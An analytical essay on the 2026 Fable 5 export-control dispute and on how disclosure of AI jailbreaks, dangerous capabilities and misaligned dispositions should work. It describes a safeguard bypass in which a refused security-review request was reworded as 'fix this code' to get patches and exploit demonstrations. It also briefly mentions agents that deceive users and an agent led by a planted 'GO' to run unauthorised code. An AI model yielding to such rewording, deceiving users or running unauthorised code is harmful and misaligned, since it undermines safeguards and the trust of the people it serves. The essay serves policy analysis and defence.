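On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to vetted defenders. By then, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. Anthropic warned at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

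Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the safeguards. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A person quoted in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. White House officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

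On Friday 12 June, officials phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. They cited a national security threat but gave no details, an Anthropic source says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter forbidding the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

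The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m. By the time Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night, he had realised that the order effectively meant taking the models offline. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official says Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

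### "Fix this code"

Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read Amazon's report and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known CVE entries and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security issues, and Fable refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and Fable produced patches. The researchers took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the patches.

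Both requests draw on the same skill, since a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) points out that an attacker could therefore use the second request to locate flaws in someone else's program. An attacker could also use the test scripts, because a good way to check a patch is to try the attack it should stop.

This may be why descriptions of the report differ. Moussouris writes of scripts that test patches, while Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions one case in which the model wrote a proof of concept, which is code that shows how someone could exploit a flaw. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought this ability had alarmed the White House. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he says that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. He adds that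 Fable could not find every security bug if given the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that Amazon had not claimed it could.

### Three readings of the report

| | US officials | Anthropic | Moussouris |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the technique expose? | The hacking abilities of Mythos | Routine defensive work that the filter blocked as a precaution | Routine defensive work |
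| How serious was it? | A national security risk | Minor, because weaker models could do the same | Not a bypass of the safeguards at all |
| What should have happened? | Anthropic should have fixed it or withdrawn Fable | Fable should have stayed available | The government should have left the models alone |

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the strongest version of the government's view. Officials claimed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If so, Fable's safeguards had failed in their main purpose. The published descriptions of Amazon's report don't support so strong a claim, but officials may have had other evidence. They had the NSA's opinion, and a US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests.

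In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said it did not need one. When lawyers writing for Just Security examined the order, the government had not published it or the reasons for it, so outsiders could not tell whether the government had found something worse than Amazon had.

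Officials may have had a second motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials did not raise this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak. A patch to Fable could not have resolved such a suspicion, which would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Approved users of Mythos 5 did not need to get past Fable's safeguards.

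Anthropic based its case on a comparison with other models. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws attributed to Fable in the report. All eight models it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. This argument is about marginal risk, measured against the models already on the market. It is a good argument against an emergency recall, because an attacker who lost access to Fable could have used one of the others.

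Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. It doesn't show what the same request would have produced on harder code, where a Mythos-class model might find flaws that the others miss. Anthropic's first statement made the finding sound milder than its later one did. On 12 June, the company described a demonstration involving a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention exploit code.

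The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a defect. An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Every developer that relies on such safeguards does the same. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt all new releases across the industry. Curl users can reasonably expect a known memory error to be fixed completely, but a filter that judges the purpose of a request will always make some mistakes.

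### The defenders' objection

Moussouris went further than Anthropic, writing that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would weaken the model for defence. In her view, the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. Defenders routinely find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, so a model that can't help with this is worse at security work. She added that US export controls could not apply to foreign open-weight models, many of which she expected to match Fable and Mythos within months.

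Moussouris had seen export rules cause this kind of harm before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added rules on "intrusion software" that were so broad they also covered vulnerability disclosure and the response to attacks. She served in the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the rules and won exemptions for defensive work.

Stamos organised an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift the controls. More than 40 people had signed it by the evening of 14 June. By the time Kahn reported on it the next day, about 100 had signed, including staff at Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Sophos. According to SC Media, the letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. It argued that secure code review should not count as an offensive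 capability.

The letter is good evidence that many defenders valued these models, but weaker evidence about Amazon's finding. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, and said her colleagues had signed without seeing it. The signatories' claim that the models were not uniquely good also conflicts with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as more effective at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. The claim is more convincing for what Fable did in Amazon's tests than for everything the underlying model could do.

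### What each party stood to gain or lose

Anthropic had lost its newest product while preparing to go public. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it still relied heavily on federal contracts. Anthropic therefore had reasons both to play down the finding and to settle with the government.

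The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic: the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Anthropic was suing. Sacks denied that the dispute had influenced the decision. Fable was also the first test case for a June executive order on advanced AI, according to Fox Business, so officials had a new policy to defend. Officials said Anthropic had dismissed their concerns and refused to act. A source close to the company said Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

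Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power, so it had a reason not to exaggerate. That makes its warning somewhat more credible. But the warning may have amounted to less than officials later claimed, and Amazon declined to discuss what it had told them.

Moussouris had read the report at Anthropic's request. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, and her company sells help with managing vulnerabilities. According to Kahn, the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat". Stamos worked for Corridor, a security start-up. Anthropic's attempt to make a fix is better evidence than these connections, which don't settle whether Moussouris was right about the fix.

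### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), decided the first changes weren't good enough. Anthropic then made more changes.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore it to a list of more than 100 approved US companies and federal agencies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). His letter referred to "diversion risks", an export-control term for the danger that a product will reach people who should not have it. Controlling who could use Mythos was a large part of the safeguard.

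On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic had trained the filter to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was not clear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were strong overall but had a gap that officials would not accept.

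The filter restricted access to the behaviour without removing the capability. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. A blocked user may therefore get much the same help from the weaker model, unless its own safeguards stop the request. The filter would matter more for difficult flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

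The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in the report. The curl patch rejects every overlong host name, however an attacker delivers it, but a filter trained on one way of asking for help may miss another. Anthropic therefore also opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting new jailbreaks.

As Moussouris had predicted, the new filter affected harmless work. Anthropic acknowledged that it flagged more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging. The company promised to reduce these false alarms, but its announcement did not say how many there were. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity filters should and should not block, together with a draft severity scale for jailbreaks. It classed "fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities" as benign use, which the filters are not intended to stop. It also rated finding flaws that other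 models can already find as low-risk.

Much of what Amazon's researchers had asked for falls into those two categories. Anthropic had therefore trained a filter to block some behaviour that it would have preferred to allow. It will be hard to make the filter more precise, because a developer and an attacker can submit the same code with the same three words. Moussouris was wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block the technique, but she was largely right that blocking it would also block legitimate requests.

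The case also shows that a developer may be safer from sanctions with fewer safeguards if governments act on reported bypasses without comparing what the models can do. Other models could do the same work without a bypass, according to Anthropic, so nobody could report a jailbreak in them. Fable had a reportable flaw because Anthropic had set a stricter rule for it, which the researchers got round.

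### How much carries over to misalignment

The dispute over Fable was about what the model would do on request. In Amazon's tests, as Moussouris and Anthropic describe them, it repaired code when asked and did not deceive the researchers or pursue an aim they had not given it. It refused one wording of a request and accepted another, which shows a gap in the safeguards but is little evidence about the model's disposition. The new filter is therefore no evidence that a developer can repair a misaligned model.

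Withdrawal would have stopped a deceptive agent as surely as it stopped people looking for software flaws, but the other measures dealt only with misuse. A licence based on nationality does not protect an American whose agent deceives them. Restoring Mythos to trusted organisations made sense because the main worry was what other people might do with it, but if Mythos had been deceiving its users, those organisations would have been harmed first.

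Officials would also have found it harder to decide when to let the model return if the reported problem had been a tendency to deceive. Anthropic could run Amazon's technique against the new filter and count how often it got through, but stopping the example of deception in the original report would show very little about how the model behaves elsewhere.

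## Does publishing such findings help defenders or attackers more?

The curl team kept its bug secret until a patch was ready, then published both together. Readers could then upgrade immediately. A report of a dangerous capability usually comes without a patch, so the case for publishing it depends on what else defenders could do with the information and what attackers could do with it.

### Two slogans

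Computer scientists like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain how both could be good advice. Peter Swire, a legal scholar, asked how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The answers produce four cases:

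- It helps defenders a lot and attackers little, as open-source programmers believe of publishing their code.
- It helps attackers a lot and defenders little, as when an army reveals where it has laid mines.
- It helps both a lot, which favours sharing it only with trusted defenders.
- It helps neither much, usually because the information is already public.

Software tends towards the first case because attackers can easily try again. Anyone can buy a copy of a popular program and attack it at home, learning from each failure, so secrecy about its weaknesses doesn't last. A hidden minefield, by contrast, may stop an army the first time. Disclosure is also more useful when a product has many users whom nobody can warn privately or order to install a fix, as curl does. Attackers can probe a public chatbot just as easily, although a developer that hosts the model can watch for this and close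 accounts.

The security specialist Adam Shostack objected that defenders find it hard to estimate how much attackers learn. He warned in *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack, 2004) that people who underestimate this make bad decisions, because they assume a discovery will take attackers weeks. Swire agreed that the estimate was often hard. Any judgement about an AI finding relies on the same difficult estimate.

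### Five factors

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) divided Swire's two questions into more specific factors and applied them to AI research.

The more likely attackers are to discover a finding themselves or hear it from other attackers, the less harm publishing it does. Defenders likewise gain little from a warning about something they already know. Shevlane and Dafoe reject one popular version of this argument, that publishing does little harm because another research group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasoned this way, every finding would be published, so they advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

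Attackers can use a published finding only if they understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Ready-made attack code extends this group to novices, while a scientific insight matters most to experts. Deciding what to publish can therefore matter as much as deciding whether to publish.

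Whether publishing a finding helps defenders depends partly on how many more people it leads to work on a defence. An announcement may attract new researchers to the problem, or it may reach only people who were already working on it.

**Does a defence exist?** Sometimes a superficial change removes the weakness, and sometimes the weakness is part of how the system works.

**How hard is the defence to deploy?** A website's owner can fix a flaw for every user by changing the site's code once, but some defences require millions of people to act.

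Most of these factors favor disclosing software bugs. Attackers could often find the bug themselves, a vendor can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the problem, and many programs update automatically. Longpre and colleagues cite research finding that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up companies' patches. But *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure of a flaw made attacks spread faster and reach more targets than limited disclosure did. In a London School of Economics blog post, the researchers add that the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. They infer that defenders had put countermeasures in place faster.

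Publishing flaws works less well for physical locks than for software. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer-security researcher, showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and this would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the customs of computer security in a field where the last two factors were much less favourable.

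Publishing research on how to make a dangerous virus can be even worse. Scientists have never produced a vaccine for HIV, and if a new pathogen were as hard to defend against, instructions for making it would help attackers far more than doctors. The case for publishing is stronger when researchers could develop a treatment in reasonable time. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider uranium enrichment, where publishing a centrifuge design wouldn't help anyone build better bunkers.

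### The argument over GPT-2

OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on computer security to argue for more openness. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code, arguing that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first said such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they carried risks but argued that, as in security research, people needed access to guard against them. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published the result to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that software researchers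 often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments were circular. A month is enough time for a vendor to patch a software bug, but nobody was developing a similar fix for readers' tendency to believe fake news. AI often imitates people, so the weakness it exploits may be an ordinary social habit. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by telephone. The "vulnerability" was employees' habit of recognising their boss by voice, which a company can't easily change.

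Grover's makers hoped the model would help detect fake text. But when they used the detector to screen Grover's articles, the ones that passed were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could screen articles the same way. To use even a good detector of fake voices, a company might have to monitor its calls and tolerate false alarms.

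The students had a fair point about capable attackers, since a government running a disinformation campaign might well build its own model. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power, and that someone who can copy a published idea may not have been able to come up with it. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in "a significant fraction of cases", more often than in computer security. They left out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress. Openness can also help outsiders hold a developer or a government to account. Outsiders could hardly do this in the Fable dispute while the order and the reasons for it were unpublished.

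### Three findings compared

The GPT-2 debate was about releasing a technology. A report that an existing model is dangerous discloses much less if it leaves out the method. The table shows how the five factors apply to three such reports.

| | Dangerous capability in a closed model | The same capability in an open-weight model | Misaligned disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn it anyway? | Quite likely, if they can use the model | Very likely, since anyone can test it | Seldom matters, because the harm needs no attacker |
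| Can they use it? | Only with access, and if they get past the safeguards | Yes, with enough skill and computing power | Sometimes, by provoking the behaviour |
| Who might work on a defence? | The developer and the likely targets | Mainly the likely targets | The developer and users |
| Does a defence exist? | Filters, limits on access and better-protected targets | Better-protected targets, where protection is possible | Checking the model's work, switching models and perhaps retraining |
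| How costly is it to spread? | Little for a filter, much more for the targets | A lot, since attackers can keep old copies | Little for a new version, more for constant checking |

The case for publishing is stronger when a model can write exploits than when it can write fake news, because exploits target computers, which maintainers can patch. But each patch removes only one of the flaws that a model could exploit. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, there may be nothing comparable to patch.

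Suppose, for illustration, that attackers make 100 attempts a month and half succeed. Publication changes both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, so it helps attackers more if over 50 attempts a month then succeed.

| What becomes public | Attempts | Share that succeed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| A software bug, with its patch | 300 | 10% | 30 |
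| A closed model's capability, without the method | 110 | 40% | 44 |
| An open-weight model's capability, with the method | 200 | 40% | 80 |

Publication reduces harm only if the success rate falls by a larger factor than attempts rise. In the last row, attempts double, so the success rate would have to fall below 25%. If most attackers had already worked out the method, attempts might rise only to 120, of which 48 would succeed, and publishing would be slightly better than silence. The decision can therefore depend on how much attackers already know, which Shostack said people estimate badly.

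For a closed model, the developer can often shift the balance toward defenders by adding a filter before anyone publishes a jailbreak, so a short embargo makes sense, much as it did for curl. For an open-weight model, waiting for the developer achieves little, but a delay can still help if hospitals, software maintainers or other likely targets use the time to prepare. Otherwise the finder's best option is probably to publish a warning and withhold the method. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly suggest that researchers could release defensive tools and keep some knowledge within a trusted community.

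### When there is no attacker to inform

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is about deliberate misuse. They discuss unsafe defects, such as a text generator's tendency to write offensive material, only in an appendix. There, the concern is people who use a technology carelessly or put other goals ahead of safety, and publishing the technology could lead more such people to use it. They add that the main remedy for defects is to fix the technology itself, and that researchers could delay publication until they have done so.

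That advice suits a model that nobody outside the developer is using yet. Once a model is in use, keeping quiet about a defect leaves people using it without knowing about the defect. The agent discussed earlier, which deceives its user in 0.3% of tasks and handles 100,000 tasks a month, would deceive users about 900 times during a 90-day embargo. If a public warning would have led staff to catch a third of these deceptions, the embargo lets 300 more go uncaught. Publication does not make the agent deceive people more often, so no rise in attempts offsets the benefit of the warning.

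Publishing these findings still carries some risks. An outsider could exploit certain dispositions, as when an anonymous "GO" led an agent to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face. A finder could describe the tendency at once but withhold the wording that triggers it. Publishing every test scenario could also backfire if developers trained on them, since Anthropic found that training on test-like scenarios improved scores without removing misalignment elsewhere. Testers could keep some scenarios private while publishing the failure rate and the kinds of task involved. A false report could drive users to a worse model, so it is reasonable to give the developer some time to check it. None of these precautions requires withholding the finding from users until the developer has retrained the model.

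### When AI finds bugs faster than people fix them

In 2020, conditions in software favoured publishing flaws, but AI has since made them less favourable. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) lists three conditions under which coordinated disclosure gives defenders a head start: attackers do not yet know of the flaw, the vendor patches it before attackers find it, and users can install the patch before anyone turns it into an exploit.

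Researchers now independently find the same bug much more often. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says that people who find a bug with AI "must treat it as public", because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors this spring, but other people who had found the flaw independently broke the embargo within hours. The same article reports that turning one patch into an exploit took 30 minutes, work that used to take experienced specialists days.

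Vendors also have more to fix. According to Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026), Project Zero, Google's bug-finding team, now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 600 flaws in July, a record. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company's network as a set of linked systems with limited repair capacity. Its results suggest that finding flaws faster protects the company only if it also repairs them faster or reduces the number of systems an attacker can reach.

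Some people conclude that secrecy should end sooner. In a May debate among open-source developers, Bachmeyer's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) argued that projects should refuse embargoes for bugs found with AI, because working in secret slows the repair and a criminal with the same tool may already know about the bug. Project Zero used to allow 90 days for a fix and 30 more for users to install it. Since November it has published 90 days after the report, whether or not a fix exists, and it will shorten this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Also in November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that its 90-day deadline would drop to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January.

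Others want to keep more time for private repair. ROI AI, the company Bachmeyer was replying to, had argued that public reports put maintainers under pressure and help attackers. Vendors told Google's Project Zero that an abrupt change would expose users to unfixed flaws, and that some companies might stop trying to meet deadlines they could not keep. They also feared that bugs with a deadline would displace more serious bugs that had none. Project Zero phased in its policy partly for these reasons. Fox (2026) of Red Hat maintains in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI cannot override the need for a process based on people and trust. At the July forum of the CVE Program, Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security objected to any talk of an apocalypse, since only a small fraction of published flaws ever need urgent action.

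The case for openness is strongest for bugs that widely available models can find, because duplicate reports are direct evidence that secrecy has failed. A bug that only a restricted model can find may stay private for longer, though Anthropic says that rediscovery is rising as models improve. As a compromise, the kernel team discusses the bug in public but withholds the code that triggers it. This is similar to publishing a capability without the method, and it may be growing less effective. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit from little more than a rumour of what the bug concerned. A vague public warning could therefore help attackers almost as much as a full report.

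These shorter deadlines don't transfer easily to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic justifies its own by arguing that other people will soon find the same bug and that AI can help write the fix. The first reason may well apply to a capability, since other testers can examine the same model, but a developer often cannot remove the capability. A 30-day deadline might just make the method public with nothing fixed. Even for software, Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for flaws in critical infrastructure, and Project Zero made an exception for Spectre.

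*The Oracle's Gambit* instead considers when to release the model. A developer can temporarily give defenders a more capable model than attackers have, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This lead lasts only until attackers get a comparable model, and it protects only the systems that defenders repair in the meantime. AI may speed up those repairs. At the CVE forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed had needed no human changes, though people still reviewed them.

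## What would a disclosure system for these findings need?

People who find software bugs have an established system for reporting them, which people who find AI problems lack. CERT/CC has taken reports and coordinated fixes since 1988, many vendors promise not to sue over good-faith research, and finders generally expect to publish eventually. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that AI developers should adopt the same system. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence that its model would give step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. When the two tried Google's reporting tools, they found a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints, neither of which came with a promise of action.

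OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports about weapons-related output, but finders must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss "even resolved" findings without its consent. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks lets anyone report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies and publish once the timing is settled. This programme is good evidence for Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view that better reporting needs no technical breakthrough. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have also supported reward programmes for AI safeguards by analogy with ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

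However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write about jailbreaks, which they say companies can usually fix once they know about them. A developer often can't fix a dangerous capability or a misaligned disposition, even after learning about it. The argument for existing channels and legal protections still applies to those findings, but the later steps of the routine need to change more.

### What people could report

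The CVE programme applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product. Cattell and colleagues would instead judge each model against its own model card. The card would set out what the model is for, how well it should perform, and which known problems the vendor does not expect to fix within a year. A finder would submit sample inputs and outputs and explain how they contradict the card. If the vendor rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel that could see the vendor's confidential data. Hundreds of testers tried a version of this process at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024.

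This approach suits most reports of deception, because a developer would be very unlikely to list deceiving users as an intended use, but it doesn't suit permanent capabilities. A developer could list exploit-writing as a known problem with no planned fix, which would put later reports about it out of scope. The proposal partly guards against this, since the panel could recommend publishing some out-of-scope problems because of their potential impact.

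In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a reward programme for safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the harm is plausible and material, so a report of a deceptive agent might qualify. A finding outside the listed categories needs a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which a capability such as exploit writing seldom has. SecurityWeek reports that the programme pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with recommended steps or mitigations. These rules are sensible for awarding money, but a disclosure system that used them to decide which reports to read would exclude many findings with no fix.

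FLARE-AI, the reporting system described in the second section, has much broader rules. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, incident databases and security bodies, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most asked only for the model's name, although developers said they also needed its version, how the person reporting had accessed it and where that person was.

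FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident. Its form begins with three questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Reporters must fill in only six fields but can fill in as many as 30. Both kinds of finding fit this form. A reporter would enter a capability that has not yet harmed anyone as something an attacker could use, and could enter a tendency to deceive as a hazard without an attacker. The disadvantage is that recipients have more sorting to do.

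### Who needs protection

Testing a model for a disposition or a dangerous capability can break a developer's rules, because the first may take thousands of automated conversations and the second requires asking the model for dangerous work. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a summary of a 2025 paper by 34 authors, Longpre and Appel warn that terms of service forbidding "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection can deter research. They propose a safe harbour, in which a developer publishes rules for testing and promises not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke those rules.

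Some companies already offer testers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue them. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the others, but few of the companies mentioned AI at all. Even where a clause exists, it may not clearly cover someone who deliberately seeks harmful output. The promise also does not stop a developer from ending a long test by closing the tester's account, and it does not bind a prosecutor.

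The person who finds a problem may not be a researcher. An ordinary user could be the first to notice that an agent lied about its work, and OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Employees especially may want to report anonymously, but only three of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey allowed this.

### Where the report goes

A capability report is useful to the developer, who can restrict access, and to likely targets, who can protect themselves. A disposition report should reach the developer and the organisations relying on the model. In a 2022 report on machine-learning vulnerabilities, CSET similarly advised finders to inform users as well as vendors, and to emphasise protective measures other than fixes, because it expected fixes to be slow and imperfect.

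A finder is unlikely to know everyone who needs the information. Longpre and Appel therefore propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send standard reports to developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and later to the public. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that recipients could subscribe to labels. For example, Meta could receive every report labelled with its Llama 3.3 model, and an agency could receive those labelled as affecting cybersecurity.

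FLARE-AI is a system for sending one report to many recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. When they released the system on 1 July, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It connects to CERT/CC, whose specialists will review reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue CVE identifiers and publish notes. A note would usually suit these findings better than a CVE identifier, because it can warn people about a problem that does not meet the CVE definition, as CERT/CC's note on gradient descent did.

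An independent coordinator would also make it harder for a developer to ignore unwelcome findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that developers may avoid documenting risks because the records could later help someone prove negligence. A coordinator would have its own record of what the developer knew and when. But a store of unfixed findings would attract thieves, a risk that Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not keeping reports centrally, but a coordinator managing long embargoes would have to keep them somewhere.

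### Telling other developers

When several products share a faulty library, a coordinator can give all their makers the same patch. For a misaligned disposition, the test that detects it is probably the most useful thing to share, so that each developer can check its own model. The coordinator should withhold some scenarios so that developers cannot train on them. For a dangerous capability, the test itself may contain working attacks or sensitive biology. The coordinator could then run it for the other developers and send them only the results.

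Developers have little reason to volunteer these findings to competitors. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with one another, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement, since it would offer no protection if they didn't use it.

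Open-weight models are even harder to cover. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, points out that anyone may have retrained a capable open-weight model, and the original developer cannot control those versions. Nobody has a complete list of their owners. A coordinator could ask the sites that host the model to display a warning, which would reach some honest users but would not make an attacker's copy safer.

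### Judging severity

A coordinator also has to decide which reports are urgent. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- capability gain: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on
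- ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain it

Under the draft that Anthropic published in July, a finding that scores zero for capability gain is classed as informational and assessed no further. Otherwise, its total score determines which of five levels it receives, each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, but not lower it. For example, they might raise it if the technique relies on a fundamental capability for which nobody has a near-term mitigation.

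Capability gain depends on the date, so the severity of a capability can fall without any change to the model. Anthropic gives the example of a model finding Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, this would have been a large gain. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

The first two criteria transfer well from jailbreaks to dangerous capabilities. The other two assume that the attacker needs a technique to get past a safeguard. If the model has no safeguard, the attacker needs no such technique, so discoverability would presumably get the maximum score.

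The scale doesn't work for misaligned dispositions. An agent that deceives its own user would score zero for capability gain, however many people it deceived, because it gives an attacker nothing. Anthropic wrote the draft for a different purpose, so this isn't a fault in it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a rival proposal from CNAS, a Washington research institute, has much the same limit. Its criteria are how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it still works in long conversations and autonomous tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people can reproduce it.

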